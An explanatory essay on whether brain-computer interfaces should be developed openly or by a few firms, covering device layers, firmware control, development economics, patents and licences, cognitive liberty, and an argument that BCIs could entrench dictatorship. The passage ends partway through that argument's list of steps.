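# Open or Concentrated Development of Brain-Computer Interfaces, and Who Should Control Them

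## The parts of a brain-computer interface and what it means to open or control them

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records or stimulates nervous-system activity and links it to a computer or other device. In its best-known medical use, a person who cannot move or speak attempts a movement or a word, and the system turns the resulting brain activity into a cursor movement, a click or a line of text. Companies also sell BCIs to consumers as headsets for relaxation, sleep and games. A fairly small number of companies, research groups and states build the devices, write the software that interprets the signals and keep the recordings. People disagree about how much of that work should be open to outsiders and who should control it.

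A BCI consists of several pieces of hardware and software connected in sequence, and a maker can publish one and keep the next secret. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026), a review of BCIs for speech, describes a stack with neural activity at the bottom, recording hardware above it, decoding software on top, and a feedback path that lets the user see the output and adjust.

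### Inside or outside the body, recording or stimulating

A surgeon places an implanted BCI in the body, through the skull or by a catheter in a blood vessel. A wearable BCI reads signals from outside, most often by electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up faint voltages through electrodes on the scalp. *Brain-Computer Interfaces, Open-Source, and Democratizing the Future of Augmented Consciousness*, a 2021 article from the MIT Media Lab, put the price of a useful wireless headset at under $1,000, compared with tens of thousands for older laboratory equipment. The EEG signal is noisy, whereas electrodes that penetrate the cortex can pick up single neurons. However, rigid probes can inflame and scar the tissue, which makes the signal worse, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues, 2026).

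How easily a person can stop using the device matters most for the question of control. Someone unhappy with a headset can take it off, but an implant has to run for 12 to 15 years with no physical access, according to *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues, 2025), and repairing or resetting it may require another operation.

Most BCIs for communication only record brain activity. Deep brain stimulation, an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, instead sends pulses from an implanted generator to a target deep in the brain. Conventional versions stimulate continuously, regardless of the patient's state. Adaptive versions also sense rhythms between 13 and 30 hertz, which are associated with the motor symptoms, and adjust the pulses in response. Two-way devices combine a movement decoder with stimulation that restores a sense of touch.

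Who can send commands matters far more for a device that stimulates the brain than for one that only records, because a wrong command puts current into someone's brain, while a recording error produces a stray click or a word the user did not mean. European law partly reflects this difference. Schroder and colleagues read it as putting medical BCIs in Class III, the strictest class, and those that only monitor in a lower one. They report that US regulators also treat BCIs as Class III.

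### One click, from electrode to storage

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that one man used at home for more than 3,800 hours. The man, identified as T15, has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which has paralysed him and left his speech very hard to understand. At first he clicked by trying to squeeze his right fist, but with practice he stopped thinking about the fist.

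Surgeons had placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that drives speech. A maker can publish an array's geometry and materials, and a research team can publish where it put the arrays, but changing any of these afterwards requires surgery.

Wires through T15's skin carry his signals to equipment outside his head, which digitises the signal from each of 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second, producing 7.68 million measurements a second. A fully implanted device has to send its data by radio, and Mavrych and colleagues note that electrodes can produce raw data much faster than a safe wireless link can carry it. The implant's firmware, the software stored on the device itself, therefore has to discard most of the data before transmission. The discarded data never reaches the decoder, researchers or the patient. Neuralink's *Pager Plays MindPong*, a 2021 post about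 a monkey that played a video game by implant, describes one way to reduce the data. The implant detects spikes, the brief voltage jumps of nearby neurons, on 1,024 electrodes and sends one count per electrode every 25 milliseconds, or about 41,000 numbers a second in all.

A maker could publish the circuit diagrams, the firmware's source code and the rule for detecting a spike without letting anyone else change the firmware on the device. In nonbinding guidance of February 2026, the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, advises makers to let a device install only firmware that passes a cryptographic check. Typically the maker signs each version with a secret key and the device checks the signature. Whoever holds that key decides which firmware the device can install, so a patient without it can read the complete source code but cannot replace the firmware.

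Neuralink's radio link uses Bluetooth, whose specification is public, but the company decides which devices may pair with the implant and how messages are formatted. Schroder and colleagues recommend giving patients some control too, by letting them switch the wireless connection on and off and revoke a phone or laptop's permission to connect.

The decoder, the software that turns the recorded signals into an output, ran on an outside computer in both of these systems. To detect T15's clicks, it takes in 512 numbers every 10 milliseconds, two for each electrode, and computes whether "click" or "no click" is more likely. To avoid many stray clicks, the system clicks only if "click" was more likely in at least a fraction *T* of the time bins in a 70-millisecond window. T15 can adjust the sensitivity, 1 − *T*, from a menu on his screen, but the researchers control the rest. During the study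 they replaced the decoder for cursor movement, which cut his average calibration time from 16.9 minutes a day to 9.2.

A laboratory can publish a decoder's code but withhold its weights, the numbers that training fits to one person's brain. This matters little for the click decoder, since T15 recalibrates it each day. It matters more for speech decoders, which often add a language model that favours likely word sequences. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that the language model's predictions can dominate the neural evidence. The user may then get a fluent sentence that they never attempted, and an outsider without access to the model will struggle to find out how often that happens.

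BG Home, a program the laboratory wrote, passes the click to T15's own computer as an ordinary left-click. Apple has gone further by making neural signals a separate input category. Fortune (2025) reported that Apple had worked on a standard for this with Synchron, which makes an implant inserted through a blood vessel. Synchron calls the protocol BCI HID for short. Any company can publish an interface of this kind, but the owner of the operating system decides which inputs the system will accept.

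The remaining part is the recordings, which can be stored on the implant, a paired phone or a remote server. Schroder and colleagues note that memory on the implant is faster but more expensive, while remote storage holds more. T15's system saves his data, which the team uses to train later speech decoders, unless he turns on a privacy mode that stops the logging. The team has put the data behind the paper's figures on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, but has withheld the neural recordings and transcripts collected during his home use to protect his privacy.

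That caution seems right, because a recording made for one purpose can contain information useful for another. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, an earlier study with the same man, found that electrodes placed for speech also gave him accurate cursor control after 40 seconds of calibration.

### What "open" can mean

Open-source code and designs are published under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share them. An open standard is a published specification that any maker may implement, even if its own code is closed. Open data are recordings that others may download and reuse. Interoperability means that parts from different makers can work together, which no licence guarantees.

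A device can have one of these without the others. Apple's protocol lets Synchron's implant work with an iPhone without requiring either company to publish its code, which gives interoperability without open source. Neuralink's implant uses Bluetooth, a public radio standard, but Bluetooth only specifies how the packets travel, and a rival building a decoder would also need to know what the numbers inside them mean. A team that publishes its decoder but withholds its recordings has open source without open data, which is probably the right combination for a home user like T15.

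*Brain-Computer Interfaces, Open-Source, and Democratizing the Future of Augmented Consciousness* reports that many makers of consumer headsets withheld raw data or charged a high price for it. The standard licence for one popular headset, made by Emotiv, gave users only the strength of the signal in each frequency band. Such summaries leave out the relative timing of signals from different brain regions, and later analysis cannot recover it. The company can also change its closed algorithms in any update without notice, so an effect may appear or vanish in the middle of a study. The article attributes much of this to firms relying on secrecy because patents are slow to get and easy to design around. Some hobbyists hacked a sleep headband to get its raw EEG, while others bought open-source boards, such as OpenBCI's, that provide both raw data and source code.

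### Four kinds of control

Control over the design is the power to decide what the device is and how its software works. Publication affects this kind of control most directly, because outsiders who have the code and drawings can check a design, copy it or build a different one. Open Knowledge Foundation's *Governing the Brain Commons* (2026) summarises a panel on this subject held by a nonprofit that campaigns for openness in technology. Reinhold Scherer of the BCI Society told the panel that power lies with whoever controls the algorithms and platforms that interpret neural data, and that performance claims should be open to scrutiny. His point about power fits a speech decoder with a language model better than it fits T15's click, which comes from a simple linear model that he can partly tune himself.

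Control over a device in use is the power to change its settings, update it or switch it off once someone depends on it. In early 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is quadriplegic, became the first person to receive an implant in Neuralink's trial. Within weeks some of the electrode threads had pulled back from his brain, and his cursor control got worse. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that the company changed the recording algorithm, the decoder and the user interface, and that his performance then passed its earlier level. He had managed 4.6 bits per second in his first session and later reached 8.0. The company used its control well, and it is hard to see who else could have done this. Published code would have let an outside engineer propose a fix, but installing it would still have required the company's cooperation.

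Regulators also hold some of this control. For the first 280 days after his operation, T15 could use his system only with a research assistant supervising. Then an amendment to the trial's permit let his carers start it themselves, and his average use rose from 3.7 hours a day to 9.5. The FDA also recommends separate privileges for patients, clinicians and makers, so that someone who steals a patient's login cannot reach the functions reserved for clinicians and makers, but this also keeps the patient from reaching them. A hobbyist with an open-source board and unlocked firmware has no such barrier and can reprogram the device in an afternoon, so publishing the code helps the hobbyist much more than it would help someone with an implant.

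Whoever controls the data decides who keeps the recordings, who sees them and what they may be used for. Opening the code doesn't transfer that control, since an open-source app can still send every recording to a company's server, but it does make this easier to detect. T15 has to trust his team that nothing is saved while the red border is on. An outsider could check this with the source code and some proof that the computers in his home run that same code.

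Control over the market is the power to decide who else can sell, and on what terms. Published code lowers one barrier for newcomers, but they still face the cost of regulatory approval, private stores of training data and an operating-system owner's choice of which inputs to accept. Patents also remain a barrier unless the code's licence covers them. Speakers on the Open Knowledge Foundation's governance panel complained that weak patents held by a few owners can block work in the public interest. They cited TCP/IP, the basic protocols of the internet, as an example of a core that stayed open while companies built businesses on it.

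### The July 2026 panel on the layers

That discussion was part of an online summit on 15 July 2026. According to Open Knowledge Foundation's *Opening Remarks* (2026), its chief executive, Renata Ávila, wanted an "open neurotech stack" to stop proprietary restrictions from locking people out of uses of their own brain data, and to make commercial makers accountable "from birth", before the industry becomes entrenched.

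Another panel that day, also summarised by the Open Knowledge Foundation, covered BCIs from hardware to neural data. The panelists were Zoe Steine-Hanson of OpenBCI; Christoph Guger of g.tec, which makes research and medical equipment; and Harry Halpin of Nym Technologies, a privacy company. Steine-Hanson and Guger argued that openness should vary by layer. They said that open hardware and software help medical research and let outsiders build things, and that recent training workshops had drawn thousands of people. They also said that some firmware and medical devices stay closed for safety, partly because of rules on electromagnetic interference.

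The risk of radio interference is a reason to stop people installing altered firmware, but not to keep the source code secret. Firmware can set how a device's radio transmits, and a careless change could take it outside the limits its maker tested. A signature check can block altered firmware whether or not the code is public. US law already requires makers of networked medical devices to list their software components for the FDA, including open-source ones, so the regulator is used to published code in medical devices. Certification is probably a better argument for closure. A maker gets approval for a particular version and is responsible for it, while a volunteer's improved version would start without approval or anyone responsible for it.

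The panel wanted neural data to stay largely private, with the person recorded having access to it and control over it. The speakers worried about insurers, employers and governments getting it. Their cautionary example was the wearables market, where formats are closed and users cannot get their own raw data. They also saw a medical case for pooling recordings, for instance to predict dementia, but said this has to be balanced against the risk of misuse.

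Halpin considered open standards most important, both for interoperability and for protecting rights, although his own examples show how little a standard can do alone. Browsers could use Do Not Track, a published signal, to ask websites not to follow their users, but websites were free to ignore it. European privacy law led to so many consent requests that people stopped reading them. He therefore wanted decentralised encryption of the data and their metadata, and the panel judged encryption and real user control more reliable than corporate promises. Encryption protects recordings on the way to a decoder and in later storage, but an ordinary decoder has to read the signals unencrypted, so whoever runs it can see them. On the governance panel, Iness Ben Guirat of the Université Libre de Bruxelles objected more broadly that technical fixes cannot by themselves correct a flawed business model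 or an imbalance of power.

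## Economic arguments for open and for proprietary development

Clinical trials are typically the largest expense in bringing an implant to market, so free code can reduce only part of the cost. In *Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US*, Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues (2022) estimated the average cost of developing a new Class III treatment device at $54 million. About $20 million goes to design, prototypes and animal tests, $32 million to trials in patients and $2 million to the FDA's review. The estimate covers pacemakers and other high-risk devices, and the $20 million figure is based on expert opinion, so it is only a rough guide to what a BCI would cost.

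### What a shared base saves

Every implant needs software to run its radio link, store its settings and shut it down safely when something fails. If five companies each write their own, they pay for much the same work five times. Sharing the software would save them money, and sharing the regulatory paperwork as well would save more. As Loeb and Richmond (2021) explain in *Turning Neural Prosthetics Into Viable Products*, the FDA generally won't accept test data from a prototype unless its makers built it under a formal quality system, which most university laboratories don't have.

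Patel, Pikov and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the development of bioelectronic medicine*, describe open libraries meant to fill this gap. The US National Institutes of Health funded them through SPARC, a programme of more than $350 million on stimulating the nerves of internal organs. The libraries contain hardware designs, firmware, manufacturing steps, test procedures and validation reports, designed to comply with FDA rules. Patel and colleagues expect the libraries to lower the barrier to entry, but Pikov has a stake in that forecast because his company, Medipace, helps develop OpenNerve, one of the open devices.

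In a hypothetical example, five firms each need $10 million of software, of which $8 million is common to all five and $2 million is specific to each firm. A shared version of the common software costs $10 million rather than $8 million because it has to work with five devices, and each firm then spends $1 million adapting and testing it.

| Cost | Five separate efforts | One shared base |
|---|---|---|
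| Common software | 5 × $8m = $40m | $10m |
| Each firm's additions | 5 × $2m = $10m | 5 × $2m = $10m |
| Adapting and testing the base | none | 5 × $1m = $5m |
| Total | $50m | $25m |
| Per firm, if they split the base equally | $10m | $5m |

With only two firms, each would still pay $8 million, and a firm that built the shared version alone would spend $3 million more than it would on a version it did not share.

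A $5 million saving is about 9% of a $54 million outlay. It is worth more to an investor who backs many devices, because most of them fail. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that about 14% of devices get from early design to approval. When they add the cost of the failures and the return investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime, the $54 million rises to $522 million per approved device, 85% of it from the stage before human trials. By the same calculation, saving $5 million at that stage is worth about $110 million per approved device, or 21%. That figure is very uncertain, since their range for the total runs from $205 million to $3.4 billion, but early savings are clearly worth more than their share of the $54 million.

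Each firm would still rather wait for the other four to pay for the base, which is a good reason for public funding. A contractor can also spread the cost among firms without publishing anything. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) mentions CCC, an engineering company in Uruguay that developed pulse generators for more than 20 US start-ups.

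### The cost of leaving a supplier

A newcomer also has to win over people who already use someone else's device. These users will stay as long as switching would cost them more than their supplier's price premium over the remaining life of the device. If the newcomer's product is better, the value of the improvement is added to that premium.

For a headset, *S* is the price of another headset and the time spent learning to use it. For an implant, it may include another operation. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (Lampert, Baker and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of discussions among clinicians, engineers and companies, cites an estimate of $75,505 for removing a device and implanting another. Spread over 15 years, that would let a maker charge about $5,000 a year more than a rival before switching saved the patient money. The real barrier is higher, because scar tissue grows around the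 electrodes and removing them can be riskier than implanting them. US insurers generally have no legal duty to pay for removal unless there is a physical medical reason. A maker can also take advantage of a patient who can't easily switch by letting its support get worse, without raising the price.

How much common interfaces lower *S* depends on which parts they connect. A common connector would let a surgeon replace the pulse generator in a patient's chest and leave the electrodes in the brain. Adapters already make the connectors of Medtronic, Abbott and Boston Scientific compatible, though no formal design standard exists. A common radio protocol would probably help a BCI user more, because the user could then change decoders without surgery. Most companies use their own receivers instead, partly for security but mainly, according to Lampert and colleagues, because they sell complete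 systems. Lampert and colleagues also report that companies with large market shares often resist standards for fear of helping competitors. One would expect this if high switching costs protect those companies' prices.

Defenders of closed systems can reply that makers must compete for patients before surgery, and that a maker expecting years of income from each patient can afford to charge less at the start. This argument holds only if the buyer can foresee the later costs. A hospital that buys many devices might be able to, and Loeb and Richmond note that hospitals, rather than individual doctors, increasingly choose devices and push to renegotiate prices. A patient can hardly predict what a start-up will charge in ten years, or whether it will still exist.

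### Recordings, apps and outside contributors

A maker with more users collects more recordings and can use them to train a better decoder, which attracts more users. Medtronic's brain-sensing stimulators are already in tens of thousands of patients, according to Fleeting and colleagues, and the company expects data on this scale to guide future therapies. A start-up with 20 trial participants can't collect as much data, and publishing code doesn't help it catch up, because the advantage comes from the recordings.

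The strength of this feedback depends on how much one person's signals help decode another's. T15 recalibrates his click decoder on his own signals every day, so click data from 10,000 other people would add little. A speech decoder trained across many people could gain much more, though returns probably still diminish. If, for illustration, the avoidable part of a decoder's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users, a maker with 10,000 users would have a tenth of the avoidable error of a maker with 100. If both makers had a hundred times as many users, the ratio would be the same, but both errors might be too small to notice. On this assumption, a lead in data matters most early on, when pooling recordings would also help newcomers most.

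A two-sided platform produces a similar effect. Patients prefer an implant that works with many apps, and developers write for the implant with many patients, so a leading company can widen its lead even if its device is no better. The effect is weak for today's cursor BCIs, because the computer treats a system like T15's as a mouse, which lets it work with existing programs. The effect would grow if apps began to need richer signals that only one company supplied. Publishing an interface could then help its owner as much as anyone else. CorTec, a German company, offers a programming interface for its Brain Interchange implant in several common languages, and whatever outsiders write with it makes the implant more attractive. If several makers supported the same interface, they would share that benefit.

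Outsiders are most useful to groups too small to interest the manufacturer. Lampert and colleagues report that researchers studying depression have to use implants designed for epilepsy or movement disorders. Each lacks at least one basic convenience, such as an easy way to mark an event or a clock that adjusts for daylight saving time. A programmer with the source code could fix the clock, but someone would have to check that the change didn't disrupt the stimulation. As a compromise, Boston Scientific's Chronos research software lets investigators try new stimulation patterns on the company's commercial devices within established safety limits.

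### What investors are paying for

The investment case for proprietary development rests mainly on the cost of trials. Loeb and Richmond argue that most investors are unlikely to commit the necessary money without patent protection against cheaper imitations. Their example is a $10 million investment made after animal tests but before trials in patients. The chance of success at that point is generally below 10%, so the investor needs a potential profit of more than $100 million. Device makers typically keep about 10% of their sales as net profit, so earning that much would require more than $1 billion in sales, or at least 10,000 patients at $100,000 each. Investors in later rounds also want a return.

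Makers fear imitators because their margin is thin. On these figures, the maker earns $10,000 on each sale. If a copy forced the price down by 5% while costs stayed the same, that profit would halve and the maker would need 20,000 patients. That many patients may be hard to find for a device aimed at a small group, such as people with quadriplegia.

Investors do need something exclusive, then, but it doesn't have to be the software. A rival that copied a published decoder would still have to put its own Class III device through trials. Loeb and Richmond add that clinicians' loyalty to familiar products can keep competitors out even without patents. A patent may have few years left by the time the product earns much. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and academic inventors often file more than a decade before the product reaches the market, although the maker can apply for up to five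 extra years. Researchers began testing the forerunner of the Clarion cochlear implant in patients around 1974, but the product wasn't profitable until about 1999. Part of that delay came from the long effort to get insurers to pay. An imitator gains most from that effort, because a similar device may be able to use the coverage decisions and billing codes that the pioneer secured.

Some people who work on neurotechnology argue that patents give a single company more power in their field than in software, and that large companies have bought smaller rivals' patents and left them unused. The first claim seems right for implants, because a company that designs around a patented electrode may have to repeat years of safety testing, while a programmer can often write different code that does the same job. The second claim would need named cases to support it.

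In 2005 IBM and the Open Source Development Labs set up a collection of patents that open-source developers could use without paying royalties. In *Patent Commons, Thickets, and Open Source Software Entry by Start-Up Firms*, Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman found that as the collection grew in a software market, more start-ups entered that market with open-source products. The effect was larger where patent ownership was more concentrated. The published version, *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy*, also credits IBM's promise not to assert its patents against open-source developers. If patents are a bigger obstacle for implants than for software, a similar release could have a larger effect on implants, but start-ups would still have to pay for trials.

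### One responsible maker and early standards

Proprietary makers also argue that one party must be responsible for the whole device. According to Loeb and Richmond, it became apparent in the 1990s that about half of adverse events involved devices that met their manufacturing specifications but were poorly designed for their actual use. The FDA responded with rules on the design process. Mixing parts from different makers adds to this risk, because the combination can fail even if every part passes its own tests. The FDA accepts applications in modules but usually expects a single sponsor, according to Lampert and colleagues, and nobody has settled who is liable when a mixed system fails.

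That is a good argument for having one responsible company, but that company can use open designs. It can take a published pulse generator, test the complete system and submit the application under its own name. The Think Tank's plan for sustaining open-source devices includes an FDA master file, a dossier that a supplier submits once and other companies can cite in their applications.

The danger of fixing standards too early is more serious. Some implanted BCIs have 32 electrodes or fewer, while another has up to 1,684, and a connector standard written for the smaller ones would not have suited the largest. Lampert and colleagues accept that premature standards may slow progress while people are still finding out what users need, but they reject waiting for the technology to reach its limits. They want strict standards for antennas, chargers and external controllers, because a patient whose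 maker discontinues a proprietary charger may end up with a useless implant. Starting with these parts seems sensible, since a mediocre charger standard would make devices slightly less convenient, whereas a mediocre electrode standard could hold back decoders for years.

### The Think Tank's list and the choice of licence

The 13th Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank, a meeting of clinicians, engineers and companies in September 2025, considered many of these arguments together. Fleeting and colleagues list its advantages for open-source development:

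- less time and money to develop a device, and so a lower barrier to entry
- ample regulatory documentation
- more features, contributed by the public
- better safety through public scrutiny
- standard parts that protect against device abandonment
- modular designs and easier customisation

They also list the difficulties:

- venture capitalists may resist funding start-ups that use open-source devices
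- the FDA may resist "platform" devices
- publicly contributed features may be of questionable quality
- malicious people can get at the firmware
- standardisation takes time and may slow innovation

The list does not quantify any of these, and public access to the code can both help and harm safety. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether anyone has time to look for flaws and whether the maker can fix them quickly. The savings should matter most in a start-up's precarious early period, which the proceedings call the "valley of death".

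To address these difficulties, the proceedings propose a permissive Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the design as long as they credit it. A start-up can still patent what it adds, including new medical uses, targets in the body, leads, surgical methods, stimulation settings and algorithms. This gives investors something exclusive but does less for patients, because leads and their placement are among the hardest things to change after an operation. Someone with an open pulse generator could therefore still depend on one company. CC BY also grants no patent rights, so a start-up could follow the licence exactly and still infringe a contributor's patent, unless contributors promise not to sue or put their patents in a pool.

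A copyleft licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish it on the same terms. BCI2000, a widely used research program, uses one such licence, the GNU General Public License. *Open-source hardware for medical devices* lists OpenBCI's boards under a share-alike licence, which applies the same idea to designs. The firmware and schematics of *Neurochip3*, a device that records from and stimulates the brain in animal research, have a permissive MIT licence, so a company could turn them into a closed product. *Design and evaluation of a voltage-controlled current source for galvanic vestibular stimulation research* presents a $22 circuit under a compromise between the two, a "weakly reciprocal" licence from CERN, the European physics laboratory. Anyone who distributes a modified circuit must share the changes but may build it into a larger product that stays closed.

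Copyleft prevents an established company from taking the shared base, improving it in private and selling the result. It also leaves a start-up with less to offer investors. For implants, where the trials cost more than the code, a permissive licence will probably bring in more companies. Copyleft's effect on investment matters much less for laboratory software, which doesn't need trials. Under either licence, someone has to maintain the base for as long as people have the implants, and the Think Tank looked mainly to clinicians and clinician-led start-ups to raise the money.

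### When open software strengthens an incumbent

The best evidence that open code creates companies comes from the wider technology industry. Wright, Nagle and Greenstein (2023), in *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship*, found that greater participation in GitHub in a country was followed by more new technology ventures there the next year. Nagle and Greenstein (2020), in a working paper with the same title, estimated that 1% more code contributions led to between 0.1% and 0.5% more ventures. The 2023 study's tests could not reject a causal explanation, but that does not prove one. The study also found that open source complemented the resources a country already had. This suggests that free BCI code will help most where newcomers can already get hardware, surgeons and money for trials.

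Cheap hardware doesn't remove the obstacle either. *A Wearable Open-Source Neuroprosthesis/Neuro-Orthosis for Restoring Hand Function* describes a downloadable device that restores hand movement by electrical stimulation. Prototypes cost about €200 each in a batch of ten, but the article names high certification costs as a reason investors find such systems unattractive. Less risky devices cost less to bring to market. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* cites a 2010 survey in which companies spent an average of $31 million to bring a low-to-moderate-risk device to market and $94 million for one in the highest class. The $5 million saving from the earlier illustration would be about 16% of the first figure and 5% of the second.

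An established maker may gain more than a newcomer from the same free software. It can add features to an approved device through a supplement to its existing approval, which Sertkaya and colleagues describe as much cheaper than a new application. If a new feature would cost it $8 million and open software saved $5 million of that, its cost would fall by more than 60%. The same saving would cut the newcomer's $54 million cost by 9%. Patel and colleagues report that several major implant manufacturers already prepare evidence for the FDA with the open modelling platform that SPARC paid for. Patients may well benefit, but this doesn't bring in new competitors.

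Open software is therefore most likely to help a newcomer when the device needs no surgery, when the newcomer can buy suitable hardware from a contractor, or when existing implants accept outside programs. If one company sells the only approved implant and decides which programs can run on it, better free decoders make the implant more valuable, and the company can capture much of that value by raising the price. A company can even publish the core software and keep control through the services around it, as Google has done with Android.

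## Arguments about power over minds

A company that decides which programs run on an implant can raise the price, and it can also collect signals that the user never chose to express. If the device stimulates the brain, the company may also be able to change how the user feels. Many people who argue about openness care more about this power over users' minds than about competition.

The power that BCIs give over minds is still limited. According to the Open Knowledge Foundation's *Understanding the BCI stack* (2026), BCIs cannot literally read minds, but machine learning applied to neural data could help someone predict and manipulate behaviour. Police have apparently begun to use a simple form of mind-reading. In *Nita Farahany on the neurotechnology already being used to convict criminals*, Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, describes interrogators who put an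 EEG headset on a suspect, show them details of the crime and look for the brain's automatic response to something familiar. She says the United Arab Emirates has apparently obtained murder convictions this way and India has used similar technology for years. Recognition is much easier to detect than an opinion, but it can still mislead interrogators, because an innocent suspect might recognise a detail from the news.

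Brain stimulation can unintentionally change behaviour. Harvard Gazette's *Life-changing brain tech, but with a chilling caveat* (2025) describes a 2006 case in which a patient with Parkinson's disease and no criminal record broke into a parked car when the stimulator came on, then returned to normal when it stopped. Lukas Meier, the Harvard ethicist who cites the case, says nobody can yet produce such an effect at will.

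### Keeping the interface away from a few companies

AE Studio, a software consultancy of about 120 people, began working on BCIs in 2021 because it did not trust companies like Meta or Neuralink to control "the extension of human thought". It backed Blackrock Neurotech, a rival implant maker, and later worked with Forest Neurotech, which a former AE employee co-founded. It also released open tools, including a neural data simulator, and won a decoding competition against leading laboratories.

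*BCI*, an essay on AE Studio's site, explains the distrust of companies that earn their money from advertising. Such a company has reason to collect as much data as it can, keep people on their screens and nudge them to buy things they never wanted. Meta had already bought CTRL, whose wristband reads muscle activity, and brain signals would presumably be worth more to it. On this view, both free tools for newcomers and rivals with other sources of income would limit how many minds an advertising company could reach.

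Backing a rival shifts power to another company rather than to users. The rival can start selling advertisements, or a larger company can buy it, as Meta did with CTRL. The argument also fits Meta much better than Neuralink, whose first product is a medical implant. AE Studio worked with the companies it chose to support, so it had a commercial interest in their success. It has since shifted much of its attention to AI safety, partly because it came to doubt that BCIs would improve human intelligence soon enough to help. Someone else may therefore have to maintain its open tools.

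Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, went further in September 2025 and argued that devices touching the mind must be both open and verifiable by their users. A company could publish a harmless decoder but run a different one, and verification would let users find out. This addresses the main weakness in AE Studio's approach, which is that users have to trust whoever owns the company.

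Users can't do most of the verifying themselves. Someone with paralysis can't inspect a chip inside their own skull, and a dishonest maker could build the device to misreport which code it is running. In practice, users would have to trust an independent laboratory that took apart a sample of devices before surgery, though this still seems much better than trusting the seller. Verification also shows only that the code matches the published version. A speech decoder may contain millions of fitted numbers, and someone who had all of them could still miss a bias.

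*Brain-Computer Interfaces, Open-Source, and Democratizing the Future of Augmented Consciousness*, by Bernal, Montgomery and Maes, argues that users should have their raw data and that outsiders should be able to audit the algorithms. It considers headsets that read the wearer's state and adjust what the wearer sees. Such a headset could hide doughnuts from someone trying to eat less, or cigarettes from someone whose brain was in a susceptible state. A seller of addictive products could use the same signal to pick the best moment to advertise. The paper's example is Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin. An auditor with the source code might detect this conflict of interest, which the wearer could not see.

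Bernal, Montgomery and Maes argue that audits work by comparing two security flaws. The Windows flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited had existed in closed code for more than a decade, while programmers found and fixed Heartbleed, a flaw in an open-source encryption library, in just over two years. They admit that the two flaws are hard to compare, but cite data suggesting that open-source projects fix defects faster. Their argument also assumes that people will audit the code, which is doubtful. Heartbleed lasted two years in code that much of the internet relied on, and far fewer people will read the code of a decoder with 500 users.

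They also want artists, hobbyists and schoolchildren to help decide what BCIs are for. People have been using brain signals in unplanned ways since at least 1965, when the composer Alvin Lucier and the physicist Edmond Dewan turned brain waves into a piece of music. Access to raw data lets people ask questions that a device's maker never thought of. However, taking part in a workshop or an art project does not give people a say in what a company sells.

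Finally, they argue that the benefits are too great for anyone to halt the technology. But an example in their own article shows that people can stop a particular use, even if they can't stop the whole field. A Chinese primary school tried out EEG headbands with a light on the forehead that showed how closely each pupil was paying attention. After an outcry in 2019, the authorities banned the device from the classroom and, according to the article, created a new law.

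### A right to decide about one's own brain

Farahany begins with the person's rights, then considers the device. Harvard Gazette's *We should be fighting for our cognitive liberty, says ethics expert* (2023) credits the term "cognitive liberty" to the neuroethicist Wrye Sententia and the lawyer Richard Glen Boire. Farahany defines it as self-determination over our brains and mental experiences, which includes the rights to use technology on oneself and to be free from interference. Reason's *Who Owns Your Brain Data?*, a review of her book, summarizes this as permission to hack our own brains but not to trespass on other people's minds.

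She would do this by updating three existing rights, as she explains in Nautilus' *Will neurotech force us to update human rights?* (2022). The right to privacy would explicitly include mental privacy. Freedom of thought would protect people from having their thoughts intercepted, manipulated or punished. Self-determination would cover the brain and its experiences. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, also argues for mental privacy.

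In an interview with the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences, Farahany says that self-determination includes access to one's own brain data. A headset that withholds the raw signal from its user would therefore violate this right to self-determination even if nobody misused the recordings. The right doesn't require a company to publish its code, so cognitive liberty is compatible with a closed device that gives its user all the data and shares none of it with anyone else.

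In *Nita Farahany on Ethics, Law, and Neurotechnology*, an episode of the Preposterous Universe podcast, Farahany says that recognising the right would change the default rules. At present the default favours the company collecting the data. *Tech oligarchs on the brain*, a 2026 editorial in a Norwegian medical journal, cites a survey in which 29 of 30 neurotechnology companies set no limits on the type or amount of neural data they could collect. If the default were reversed, a company would need a good reason to take the data, instead of the user needing one to refuse.

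Farahany would let people give up their mental privacy if they make an informed choice, but one of her own examples shows how little that choice may protect them. An employee wears earbuds that record brain activity. The employer offers a 2% raise, and the employee asks for 10%. The recording shows that the employee was delighted by the offer and frightened when asking for more, so the employer, who could easily have paid 10%, sticks to 2%. If most applicants accept the earbuds, anyone who refuses will look as if they have something to hide. Protecting employees probably requires a rule they can't waive.

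Christoph Bublitz of the University of Hamburg gives another reason for such a rule. Open Knowledge Foundation's *Freedom of thought in the age of neurotechnology* (2026) reports that he bases freedom of thought partly on the needs of democracy. If he is right, a person who sells access to their thoughts may also harm their fellow citizens, so that person's consent isn't enough to justify the sale.

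Some lawyers doubt that new rights are necessary. Digital Watch's *Main Topic 2*, a summary of a panel on neural data, reports Petra Zandonella's view that the privacy rights in the European Convention on Human Rights are already broad enough. If she is right, the main problem is enforcement, at least in Europe. The Convention would not help people elsewhere, and another panelist, Damien Eke, warned that questionable research could move to regions with weaker oversight.

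### Could BCIs make a dictatorship permanent?

Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that BCIs could make totalitarian rule last indefinitely. He developed the argument in a journal article, Rafferty (2021). It has five steps:

1. Dictatorships fall because citizens revolt, insiders defect or foreign armies invade.
2. A BCI that reads attitudes could expose dissenters before they act, and one that stimulates the brain could punish disloyal thoughts or prevent them. Revolt and defection would become almost impossible.
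3. Nuclear weapons deter invasion.
4. Democracies will still collapse from time to time.
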